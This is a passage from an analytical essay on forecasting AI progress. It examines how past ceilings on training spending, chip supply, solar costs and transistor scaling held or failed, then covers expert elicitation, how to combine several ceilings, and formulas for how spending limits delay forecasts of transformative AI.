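Growth nevertheless continued at about fivefold a year, and Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020. Lohn and Musser had expected growth to slow rather than stop, so this doesn't contradict them. But they advised policymakers to prioritize talent over computing power, because they expected future progress to depend far less on massive increases in compute. Anyone who took that to mean scaling was nearly over would have been badly wrong. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a follow-up report, again suggests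 that demand for the largest models was slowing.

Some of the apparent slowdown probably came from an overestimate of the original trend. Hadshar points out that a later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, or fourfold growth a year. Growth has not slowed compared with that rate.

Developers passed the engineering limit fastest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, about 9 to 22 times as many chips as Megatron-Turing had used. The price of computing also started to fall again. Lohn and Musser had noted that Nvidia's 2020 chip offered only 5% more FLOP per dollar than its 2017 chip. Since 2023, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in their most optimistic case. But it hardly improved from 2023 until a new generation of chips arrived in mid-2024, so a few years of little improvement are weak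 evidence of a ceiling.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Two years before the tournament, Cotra had forecast $1 billion for 2025.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated the amortised hardware and energy cost of GPT-4 at $40 million in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was probably too low before the tournament closed.

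For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives 80% ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). Multiplying their geometric midpoints gives a cost of about $390 million, with an 80% interval of roughly $200 million to $750 million if the three quantities are independent. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million. It gets the same figure from rental prices and from the cost of owning the chips, but both calculations start from 246 million chip-hours, an estimate based largely on vague public statements by xAI.

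The superforecasters' median was therefore about 11 times too low, and Cotra's forecast was about double the actual figure. Cotra was counting unreleased models, which she thought might cost 2 to 8 times as much as published ones, so her forecast may have been closer than that. The outcome also exceeded the median of the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecasts, which was $70 million.

Some forecasts from inside the industry were too high. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. Extrapolation did better than any of these forecasts. Cottier and colleagues found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and applying that rate to GPT-4's $40 million gives about $310 million for mid-2025. Their task was easier, though, because they were writing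 in 2024.

According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' reasoning, the low forecasts came from applying a modest multiplier to current costs. Forecasters also argued that large companies were cutting costs, that a shortage of text would keep language models small, and that some spending had been for status. The high forecasts came from choosing an anchor, such as a company's budget or an earlier megaproject, and assuming that spending would grow quickly towards it.

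The next table compares the tournament's inputs with Cotra's. The recent rates cover only a few years, but most of the forecast rates apply for decades.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Recent estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $390 million (2024), $490 million (2025) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 months |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025, revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 10¹⁸ (Grok 4) |
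| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 9 months |

The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on two of these inputs. Their forecast for FLOP per dollar was near what Grok 4 achieved, but they were predicting the retail price of a chip's peak performance, so the match may be partly luck. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but for image classification, a narrow task on which progress is probably easier than on transformative AI.

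With the tournament's medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% probability that the compute for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050, down from 46%, and a 60% probability by 2100, down from 78%. Hadshar puts the resulting median date at about 2090, compared with 2050 in Cotra's original report and 2040 after her 2022 update. Even the most aggressive tournament inputs give a date of about 2065.

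Slower growth in spending is the largest cause of the delay. If spending starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, it reaches about $300 million in 2050, an amount that Grok 4 passed in 2025. It would not reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP until the 2190s. The forecasters never set a ceiling of a few hundred million dollars, but their growth rate had the same effect for the whole period that mattered. A reviewer should therefore look for explicit ceilings and also check how much spending a slow growth rate implies decades later.

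These dates don't represent the superforecasters' own views. They gave transformative AI only a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, whereas Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs.

### A billion dollars for ever

The low scenario in *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* caps the cost of a training run at $1 billion, or about 1/100,000 of world output. The post argues for its higher ceiling of $100 billion on the grounds that capital costs make anything larger unlikely unless human-level AI has arrived or is close, but it gives no separate reason for the lower ceiling.

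The projected path towards the ceiling was too low from the start. The post assumes that spending starts at $10 million in 2020 and triples every three years. That gives about $60 million in 2025, even before the ceiling slows growth, but Grok 4 cost eight times that.

No run on Poleg's chart had exceeded the ceiling itself by July 2026, but the ceiling, which was meant to be permanent, is unlikely to last. A 100-day run using all of OpenAI's existing $31 billion Abilene data centre would exceed it, costing about $2.1 billion if the equipment lasts four years.

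Developers also spend money on things other than individual training runs. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A forecaster who used the $1 billion ceiling on a training run to predict a developer's total AI spending would have been too low by a factor of nearly 40, even though no known run had exceeded the ceiling.

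### Minimum prices for solar power

Energy modellers impose the same kind of limit upside down. Many of the models that governments use to plan climate policy assume that a technology gets cheaper as the world builds more of it, but only down to a minimum, or cost floor. A typical rule is

cost = max(floor, starting cost × (X/X₀)^(−b))

where X is the total amount built so far, X₀ is the amount built at the start, and b sets how fast costs fall. For illustration, suppose each doubling of X cuts the cost by 20% and the floor is half the starting cost. The floor then binds after about three doublings, which takes eight years if X grows 30% a year. After that, solar power never gets cheaper in the model, and the model builds less of it than it otherwise would. A floor on the cost of a unit is equivalent to a ceiling on how much a dollar can buy, so Cotra's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar works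 the same way.

Solar prices fell below floors of this kind. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) found that most such models had overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how much the world would build. They examined 2,905 projections of how fast solar system costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and none was as high as 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade.

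Henze (2023), in a master's thesis on why these forecasts went wrong, lists "unfounded cost floors" as one of several causes, along with cautious assumptions about learning and extra costs that models impose on fast-growing industries. An average projected cost decline of 2.6% a year would have been far too slow even without a floor. As with the superforecasters' spending forecasts, removing an explicit limit would have left much of the error in place.

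### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People have predicted its end for most of its history, often with good physical arguments. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated how small a transistor could be before its insulating layer broke down or current leaked through it. They concluded that a square centimetre of silicon could hold at most 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors. An H100 chip has about 10¹⁰ per square centimetre, at least a hundred times their limit. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that several obstacles to further shrinking had no known solution. Chipmakers later changed the transistor's insulating material and shape and kept shrinking it, though progress has become slower and more expensive.

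A related trend did stop. Until the mid-2000s, chipmakers lowered the voltage as they shrank transistors, so each square millimetre of chip produced about the same heat even as its clock ran faster. Lowering the voltage further requires transistors that switch on more easily, but these leak more current when off. At room temperature, the leakage can rise tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the switching threshold. Voltages fell from 5 volts to a little over 1 by the mid-2000s, but have fallen only to about 0.7 since.

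Without lower voltages, raising clock speeds made chips hotter. Desktop processor speeds rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from about 33 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, but two decades later the fastest processors run at only around 6 gigahertz. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel had warned in a 2001 talk that, if designs didn't change, chips would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and a rocket nozzle by about 2010.

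Computing power kept growing because chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more operations at once. Lohn and Musser argue that the rapid growth in AI compute was largely a by-product of this shift to parallel computing, which the industry made because it feared chips would stop improving. A forecaster in 2004 who capped clock speed at a few gigahertz would have been about right, but applying the same ceiling to computing as a whole would have ruled out the growth that AI later depended on.

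### What separates the failures from the successes

| Ceiling | Outcome | Reason given | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET: 11.5-fold yearly growth ends before 2026 | Held | Cost, chip supply, network traffic | Cheaper chips, which bought less than a year |
| Doubts about splitting training over many more chips | Failed | Network traffic | Better networks and software |
| Superforecasters: $35 million for a run by the end of 2024 | Failed | Mostly recent costs | Larger budgets |
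| Simplified model: $1 billion for a run | No known breach by July 2026 | None | Larger budgets |
| Cost floors for solar power | Failed | Often none | Cheaper materials, better cells, larger factories |
| 1972 limit on transistor density | Failed | Breakdown and leakage in the transistor | New materials and shapes |
| Heat limits on clock speed | Held | Heat and leakage | None for clock speed, parallel chips for computing |

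A ceiling could fail even when it had a physical or engineering basis. The 1972 limit was better argued than most AI forecasts, but it applied to only one transistor design. The leakage problem, by contrast, affected every conventional silicon transistor at room temperature, so a new shape could reduce it but not remove it. A reviewer should ask which designs a limit covers, and how much money people would make by finding a design it doesn't cover.

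CSET's cost ceiling held partly because Lohn and Musser allowed for falling chip prices, which they found would delay the predicted date by 11 months at most. They were also helped by an extremely fast trend, an advantage most forecasters lack. At 11.5-fold growth a year, setting a ceiling ten times too low makes the predicted date less than a year too early. For solar costs falling 15% a year, a tenfold error in the floor shifts the date by about 14 years. Rough ceilings are therefore safer on very fast trends, provided the trend is real.

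Ceilings on a component tend to hold better than ceilings on the service it provides, because there are more ways to provide the service. Clock speed levelled off while computing power kept growing, and the cost of a single training run stayed below $1 billion while one developer's spending reached tens of billions. The component that limits growth can also change within a couple of years, as it did when chips replaced power as the tightest constraint on AI. A forecast of what AI can do needs a ceiling on the service, and that ceiling has to include what all the substitutes could add.

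These seven cases can't show how often ceilings fail, because people tend to retell the failures, and few remember that a ceiling now taken for granted was once a forecast. A fairer test starts with predictions collected before the outcomes were known. Way and colleagues did something similar for cost forecasting when they checked their method against the records of more than 50 technologies, not just solar power.

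The tournament provides another such sample, with 38 of its 172 questions now settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests of ability, and experts gave 24.6%. But both groups expected too much from other technologies. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about 30 times the actual amount. Solar power's record of outperforming pessimistic forecasts was therefore a poor guide to both technologies.

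Individual forecasters, including the experts, and the median of their forecasts also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This favours extending a trend without a ceiling for two or three years unless there is a specific reason for it to stop. It is much weaker evidence about a ceiling meant to take effect in the 2040s, because many of the settled questions concerned slow-moving quantities that had little time to change.

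## Deciding how firm each ceiling is and combining them

A model leaves less probability above a firmer ceiling, and none above a hard one. The forecaster can usually choose how firm to make a ceiling based on its cause, since a law of physics will still hold in 2040, while investors can change their minds within months. If a model has several ceilings, the lowest one binds, which lowers the forecast more than people tend to expect.

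### The case for firm ceilings

Without firm ceilings, a few absurd draws can determine an average. Suppose a ceiling on spending is lognormal with a median of $300 billion. The table shows how its mean changes as the forecaster becomes less sure of the ceiling, with and without a hard limit at gross world product (GWP), about $120 trillion.

| 80% interval for the ceiling | Mean, no hard limit | Mean, clipped at GWP |
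|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $900 billion | $430 billion | $430 billion |
| $30 billion to $3 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $3 billion to $30 trillion | $191 trillion | $11 trillion |

The median is $300 billion in every row, but in the last row the mean is larger than the world economy. The hard limit removes most of the excess, but the mean is still 36 times the median. The gap matters to people who multiply the forecast by something, such as the expected profit or harm per dollar of compute, and much less for a median arrival date.

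*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) warns that uncertainty grows so quickly under exponential growth that even the median may not help with decisions. A simple precaution, which *Your model gives you a lot of information about what your prior shouldn't be* (2018) recommends, is to run the model before fitting it to data, because assumptions that look modest can imply ridiculous outcomes. If spending exceeds half of GWP in many runs, the ceilings are too loose.

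### The case against hard ones

A hard ceiling gives zero probability to everything above it, and no evidence can change a zero. Bayes' rule shows why:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds here means the odds that the ceiling is wrong. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the ceiling is wrong, divided by its probability if the ceiling is right. Suppose three forecasters all set a ceiling of $54 billion on the cost of a training run in 2032. One treats the ceiling as hard, with no chance of being wrong, while the other two allow a 1% and a 5% chance that it is wrong. Developers then sign contracts for clusters that would support a $100 billion run, and each contract is 20 times as likely if the ceiling is wrong as if it is right. We assume in the table that the contracts are independent evidence.

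| Initial probability that the ceiling is wrong | After one contract | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 95% | 99.8% |

The forecaster who allowed 1% soon catches up with the one who allowed 5%, but the forecaster with the hard ceiling stays at zero. If a run does cost $100 billion, Bayes' rule gives that forecaster zero divided by zero. Statisticians call the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under this rule, forecasters assign a probability of zero or one only to statements that are logically false or logically true.

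The documentation for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, gives similar advice. *strict or nonsensical parameter bounds* recommends against hard bounds unless they come from logic or physics, because people are rarely sure that a quantity lies inside a given range. It suggests replacing a range of 0 to 1 with a normal distribution that has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which puts about a third of the probability outside the old range. *Special-case distribution issues* applies the same warning to uniform distributions. A forecaster who draws a ceiling uniformly between 1% and 10% of GDP has set two hard bounds, perhaps without meaning to.

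In practice, few forecasters update a Monte Carlo model with Bayes' rule. Most write a new one when spending passes a ceiling. Assigning zero probability to spending above the ceiling does more harm before that happens, because people who use the forecast to decide whether to prepare for unusually fast growth will see no reason to.

The two arguments are compatible if the model has a soft ceiling below a hard one. The soft ceiling represents the forecaster's judgment and can be wrong. The hard ceiling is set where logic or physics rules out anything higher, such as 100% of GWP, and keeps the worst draws out of the average.

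### Choosing firmness from the cause

| Cause | Firmness | Treatment in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a share that cannot pass 100% | Hard | Truncate |
| Physical law | Hard once its assumptions are fixed | Give each assumption a distribution |
| Supply of chips or power | Firm within the lead time, looser afterwards | Widen the distribution each year after the lead time |
| Willingness to pay | Soft throughout | Use a wide distribution that depends on AI's success |
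| Law or policy | Depends on enforcement | Draw whether and when the limit applies |

For a physical ceiling, the forecaster should write out the calculation and mark which inputs physics fixes. *GATE* caps the world's usable computation at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, which it gets by multiplying an efficiency limit for present transistors by 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. Physics fixes the amount of sunlight, but the 1% is a choice, and a different kind of hardware could exceed the efficiency limit. Allowing 10% of the sunlight would raise the ceiling tenfold. The efficiency limit also counts 4-bit operations, whereas the speed *GATE* gives for an H100 chip counts 16-bit operations. Using the matching 16-bit limit would lower the ceiling about 16-fold. A forecaster could reasonably treat the total sunlight as a hard limit and give the other inputs probability distributions.

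Supply ceilings are firm for dates inside the lead time, because any factory that will open by then must already be under construction. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 uses a lead time of three years and an 80% interval that extends a factor of 1.2 either side of the median. After 2029 that factor grows by half each year, reaching 2.7 in 2031 and 9 in 2034, when the interval is too wide to show much about what the industry could build. Inside the lead time, the interval should extend further below the median than above it, since factories can open late but not early. Only the ceiling on total capacity is this firm, because AI's share of that capacity can rise faster.

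Willingness to pay could change within a month after one impressive model or one failed bond sale, so a ceiling based on it should have a wide distribution even for next year.

Governments could also impose a ceiling. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible obstacles to AI progress, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, but think economic pressure and international competition might override it. A legal limit on training compute would be an exact number that applies only if governments pass and enforce it. The model should therefore randomly draw whether the limit applies in each run, but keep the number fixed.

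### Questions for an expert

Nobody can observe a ceiling that spending never reaches, so questions for an expert need to be about events, starting with what would have to happen for someone to exceed the ceiling.

| Ceiling | What would have to happen? | By when? | Use of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Someone mass-produces hardware that breaks a stated assumption | First year of mass production | Chance that a run switches to a higher ceiling |
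| Supply | Companies order more machines or factories than they now plan | Last date when an order would still help | Width of the distribution after the lead time |
| Willingness to pay | AI revenue, credit or government money reaches a stated amount | First year when it could | Points on the ceiling's distribution |

The order of the questions affects the answers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) asked people on his courses for the probability that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales in 2011, and the probability that more than 2 million did. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both. An expert who hears about Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP before answering may also stay close to 1%. According to a presentation in the US National Academies archive, it is standard practice not to ask for the best guess first,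 for the same reason.

O'Hagan recommends a method called SHELF, in which the expert first gives a lower and an upper bound, chosen so that a value outside them would be very surprising. A facilitator then asks the expert to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside the bounds. If the expert would believe it, the bounds are too narrow. After this check, the expert gives a median and quartiles, which divide the possibilities into four equally likely ranges.

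SHELF uses quartiles because people handle small probabilities badly. O'Hagan asked another group how long to allow for a taxi ride that normally takes 33 minutes. Some gave a time they were 95% sure would be enough, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" would be enough. The first answers averaged about 90 minutes in both cases. The sample was small, but the result suggests that forecasters should not treat an expert's "99% upper bound" as a 99th percentile.

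The wording of a question also affects how wide a range people give. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked 264 people for high and low values of the median UK house price a year ahead. The ranges averaged about £76,000 wide among people asked for "probable" values, £91,000 among those asked for "plausible" values and £193,000 among those asked for "surprising" values. The participants were not housing experts, and the study measured the width of the ranges rather than their accuracy. Still, asking for a surprisingly high value is an easy way to get an expert to think beyond recent experience.

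Listing the ways a ceiling could be exceeded can raise the probability an expert gives to exceeding it. In another of O'Hagan's experiments, people gave an average probability of 7.7% to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next Olympics. When he split that outcome into two categories, the probabilities added up to 10.4%. The forecaster should therefore ask for the overall probability before and after listing the ways, and have the expert explain any difference.

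### From answers to a distribution

Suppose an expert names 15% as the upper bound on the share of GDP that the US AI industry could invest in 2032. When asked to imagine a report that the share was 16%, the expert decides it could be true if AI were already speeding up the economy, and raises the bound to 25%. The expert's median is 4% and the upper quartile is 6.5%.

For a lognormal distribution, the upper quartile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale, so

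log standard deviation = ln(6.5 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.674 = 0.72

The 80% interval is then 1.6% to 10%, and the chance of passing 25% is about 1 in 180. The forecaster should take these figures and the implied lower quartile of 2.5% back to the expert. If the expert thinks the chance of passing 25% is nearer 1 in 20, the lognormal's upper tail is too thin, and a mixture of two distributions, one for an ordinary future and one for an AI boom, would fit better.

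The interval is probably still too narrow. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people's 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time, and O'Hagan mentions 95% intervals that contained it perhaps only 65% of the time. Experts also do badly with fast-growing quantities. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021) found that fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' 75% intervals. Most of them underestimated how bad the pandemic would be, whereas experts overestimated the number of cases in the 2014 Ebola outbreak.

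If errors are normal on the relevant scale and centred on the right value, these results imply how much to widen the intervals. A true 50% interval extends 0.674 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a true 90% interval extends 1.645. People whose 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time should therefore make them 2.4 times as wide. The 95% intervals should be 2.1 times as wide, and the COVID-19 intervals at least 1.7 times as wide.

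Doubling the expert's log standard deviation to correct for overconfidence gives an 80% interval of 0.6% to 25% of GDP and raises the mean ceiling from 5% to 11%. It also puts about 1% of draws above 100% of GDP, so the correction makes a hard outer limit more necessary.

Doubling the width of an interval may be too much. O'Hagan points out that researchers may unconsciously choose questions with surprising answers, and that experts who fear the consequences of being wrong sometimes give intervals that are too wide. *Health Opportunity Costs* (2020), a study that asked clinicians and policy experts for estimates, used 80% intervals because experts are usually less overconfident when giving them. A forecaster can run the model with both the original and doubled widths, and look for more evidence if the result changes much.

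Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that people can roughly judge how much outcomes vary. According to an earlier version of the paper, their mistake is not widening their estimates further to allow for their own ignorance. An expert might know exactly how much the peaks of past investment booms differed, but would still have to allow for AI being unlike any of them.

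Consulting several experts helps if the forecast reflects their disagreement. O'Hagan suggests having four to eight experts judge privately, discuss their reasons and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe. The Cooke method has no discussion and gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. For a chip ceiling, a test question might be how many lithography machines ASML delivered last year.

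### Ceilings that rise as AI improves

Useful AI earns revenue and may speed up the economy, so a ceiling based on today's economy can be too low for a world with much better AI. A model needs only two lines to include this:

growth of output = 3% + b × n

ceiling on spending = s × output

Here n is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute gained since the ceiling began to bind, b is the extra growth from each OOM, and s is a fixed share. Once spending is at the ceiling, it can grow only as fast as output. Effective compute grows faster than that because chips and algorithms still improve, adding 0.57 OOM a year at the illustrative rates used earlier.

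| Extra growth per OOM | Output after ten years | Yearly growth by then | Effective compute gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35× | 3% | 5.9 OOMs |
| 2 percentage points | 2.5× | 16% | 6.1 OOMs |
| 5 percentage points | 6.5× | 43% | 6.5 OOMs |

Annual economic growth of 16% or 43% would be extraordinary, though *GATE* produces growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% while AI is automating the economy. Even 43% growth would put effective compute only 0.7 orders of magnitude ahead of where it would otherwise be after a decade, or about a year of progress, because most of the extra output arrives too late to pay for much more training.

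A rising share of output matters more. If each OOM of effective compute made investors willing to spend 1.5 times as large a share, effective compute would grow by about 0.71 OOM a year even without faster economic growth. At 2.5 times per OOM, it would grow by 0.97 OOM a year, the same as the illustrative trend without a ceiling, so the ceiling would not bind. This could not last long, because a share that started at 1% would reach 100% in a little over five years. But that may be long enough to determine the forecast, so the effect of AI progress on willingness to pay deserves more attention than its effect on GDP.

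Genewein and colleagues note that when further investment stops paying off depends on AI revenue, and that this feedback is hard to estimate. The forecaster can at least ask the expert for two ceilings, one if AI revenue keeps growing quickly and one if it stalls. Each run should then use the ceiling that matches its own AI progress up to the previous year. If it used the same year's progress, that year's spending could raise its own ceiling before anyone had seen the results.

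Supply ceilings probably rise much less. The semiconductor engineer's growth rates given earlier imply that, after ten years, human-level AI would make advanced chip production only 30% to 40% higher than it would otherwise be. A wafer takes months to go through a factory, and engineers have to run real wafers to find many faults. Genewein and colleagues also expect physical work such as making better chips to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

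Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about research. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues argue that a developer with capable artificial researchers could multiply their number by about 18 within hours or weeks. Better designs could then raise the computing power of each chip, even if factories made hardly any more chips. A model should therefore let AI progress raise the spending ceiling quickly, the performance of each chip more slowly and the number of chips very little.

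### The lowest ceiling binds

A training run needs money, electricity and chips, so whichever ceiling is lowest sets the limit. Before comparing them, the forecaster has to convert all the ceilings to the same unit, usually FLOP. Suppose the three ceilings on the largest run in some year each have a median of 10³⁰ FLOP and an 80% interval from 10²⁹ to 10³¹. If they are independent, the probability that all three are above a value x is

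P(lowest > x) = P(money > x) × P(power > x) × P(chips > x)

At the median of the lowest ceiling, this product is 0.5, so each factor is the cube root of 0.5, or 0.794. A lognormal ceiling has a 79.4% chance of being above a point 0.82 standard deviations below its median. The standard deviation is 0.78 OOM, so the median of the lowest ceiling is 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 OOM below 10³⁰, or 2.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is less than a quarter of each ceiling's own median, even though no expert gave a pessimistic answer.

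If the ceilings are fully correlated, all three rise and fall together and the median stays at 10³⁰.

| Correlation between each pair | Median of the lowest ceiling | Chance that it is above 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 25% |
| 1 | 10³⁰ | 50% |

To produce a correlation of ρ, the model can draw one standard normal value shared by all the ceilings and another for each ceiling alone, then combine them:

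position of a ceiling = √ρ × shared value + √(1 − ρ) × own value

The position is the number of standard deviations above or below the median. For power and chips, the correlation of 0.5 in Epoch AI's 2024 study is a reasonable default. A boom in AI investment would raise all three ceilings, and so would an optimistic expert who supplied all three estimates. Converting to FLOP also adds some correlation, because more efficient chips raise the power ceiling and often the chip ceiling too. The model should therefore draw chip efficiency once per run and use it for both.

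Adding ceilings to the list can lower a forecast without any new evidence. With ten independent ceilings like these, the median of the lowest would be 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Replacing the chip ceiling with separate ceilings for wafers, memory and packaging, each with the chip ceiling's old distribution, would make chips look scarcer. After splitting a ceiling, the forecaster should check that the lowest of the new ceilings still has a distribution the expert accepts for the original.

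The model also has to compare levels of supply, not growth rates. The Stanford teaching model sets growth in computing equal to the slowest growth among its inputs. By default, energy grows slowest, at 15% a year, and chip production grows 45%, so computing grows 15%. This is right only if energy is already in short supply. If there were enough power for three times today's chips, chip production would limit computing for almost five years before energy did. By then, the teaching model would underestimate computing by a factor of three.

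### One shortage as a price and a quantity

A shortage of chips raises their price, a point also made in the Stanford model. A forecaster who assumes both that fewer chips are available and that each dollar buys fewer of them may be counting the same shortage twice.

Suppose chip-makers can supply 10 million chips, which would cost $30,000 each without a shortage, and the industry is willing to spend $450 billion. That would buy 15 million chips at the ordinary price, so buyers bid the price up to $45,000, where the money buys exactly the 10 million available. The calculation needs only

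chips bought = min(supply, budget ÷ ordinary price)

If the forecaster divides the budget by the shortage price instead, the result is again 10 million, but the model now has two ceilings for one shortage. If it treats them as independent, each with an 80% interval from a third of its median to three times its median, the lower of the two in each run has a median of only 6.3 million. They are not independent, because the shortage price depends on the supply. A run with more chips should also have cheaper ones.

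A forecast for a single developer should instead divide the developer's budget by the market price of chips, including any effect of the shortage. Other buyers set that price, and a developer that pays it can usually outbid them for more chips. The forecast therefore needs no separate limit on quantity unless the developer would need a large part of the world's supply.

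## How far ceilings move the forecast date

A spending ceiling can delay the forecast arrival of transformative AI by decades or not at all. The length of the delay usually depends more on how fast chips and algorithms keep improving after spending stops growing than on the level of the ceiling.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose developers need another R orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, and the cost of the largest training run can grow by K OOMs before it reaches its ceiling. Spending grows by s OOMs a year, and price-performance and algorithms together add another g. Without a ceiling,

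years to arrival = R ÷ (s + g)

Spending reaches the ceiling after K/s years. If AI arrives sooner than that, the ceiling changes nothing. If it doesn't, spending contributes K OOMs and stops, and chips and algorithms have to supply everything else:

years to arrival = (R − K) ÷ g

The forecast date is whichever of the two is later.

Raising a binding ceiling tenfold adds one to K, which brings the date forward by 1/g years. The gain is smaller if the higher ceiling no longer binds. The second formula does not include spending growth, s, so faster growth makes spending hit the ceiling sooner but does not change the date.

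For illustration, suppose training compute grows 3.55-fold a year and price-performance 1.4-fold, which are Nesov's rates from earlier, so spending grows 2.54-fold. Suppose also that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, the largest run costs $1 billion today, and US GDP stays at a round $30 trillion. In OOMs a year, spending grows by 0.404, price-performance by 0.146 and algorithms by 0.544, so g, the sum of the last two, is 0.690.

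If R is 8, AI arrives in 7.3 years without a ceiling. A ceiling of 1% of GDP is $300 billion, which makes K 2.48, and the date becomes

(8 − 2.48) ÷ 0.690 = 8.0 years

A ceiling of 0.1% of GDP is ten times lower and gives 9.5 years. The difference between the two is 1/g, or 1.4 years.

If R is 4, AI arrives in 3.7 years and neither ceiling delays it, though spending reaches the lower ceiling of $30 billion almost exactly when effective compute reaches the requirement. The higher ceiling has no effect unless R is above 6.7. In the opening illustration, the central requirement was 3.8 OOMs away with a standard deviation of about three, so a ceiling of 1% of GDP would leave the median unchanged and delay only the later part of the distribution.

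Training compute has actually grown faster, about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. With price-performance still at 1.4-fold, the R = 8 date moves forward to 6.4 years without a ceiling but stays at 8.0 and 9.5 years with the two ceilings. The lower ceiling would now delay R = 4 by about five months.

### When algorithms slow down too

The calculation so far assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate after spending stops growing. They might not, because researchers test ideas by training models, and that takes compute.

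Suppose instead that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute. Once spending reaches its ceiling, compute grows only as fast as price-performance improves, 0.146 OOM a year instead of 0.550. Algorithmic progress falls by the same proportion, from 0.544 to 0.144. Since algorithms then always supply the same share of the total, the requirement can be restated as physical compute alone:

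R in physical compute = 8 × 0.550 ÷ (0.550 + 0.544) = 4.02 OOMs

years to arrival = (4.02 − K) ÷ 0.146

This gives 10.6 years with the higher ceiling and 17.4 with the lower one, so a tenfold change in the ceiling now moves the forecast date by 6.8 years.

| | No ceiling | 1% of GDP | 0.1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 8, algorithms unaffected | 7.3 years | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| R = 8, half of algorithmic progress slows with compute | 7.3 | 8.8 | 11.8 |
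| R = 8, all of it slows with compute | 7.3 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| R = 4, any of these | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The forecast date depends most on the assumption about algorithms. With the lower ceiling, that assumption moves the date by eight years, while a tenfold error in the ceiling moves it by only 1.4 years if algorithms are unaffected. The assumption also affects how much smaller choices matter. Letting both ceilings rise with 3% economic growth brings the first row's dates forward by less than three months, but shortens the 17.4 years to 16.0.

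The third row's slowdown in algorithmic progress would happen only if the ceiling covered a developer's whole research budget. Final training runs are a minority of research compute, so a developer facing a ceiling on the cost of one run could still spend more on experiments.

### A projected slowdown at OpenAI

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a research note by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, applies the proportional assumption to a real company's plans. It forecasts AI's time horizon, a measure devised by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a person would take to do a software task that an AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months.

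The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

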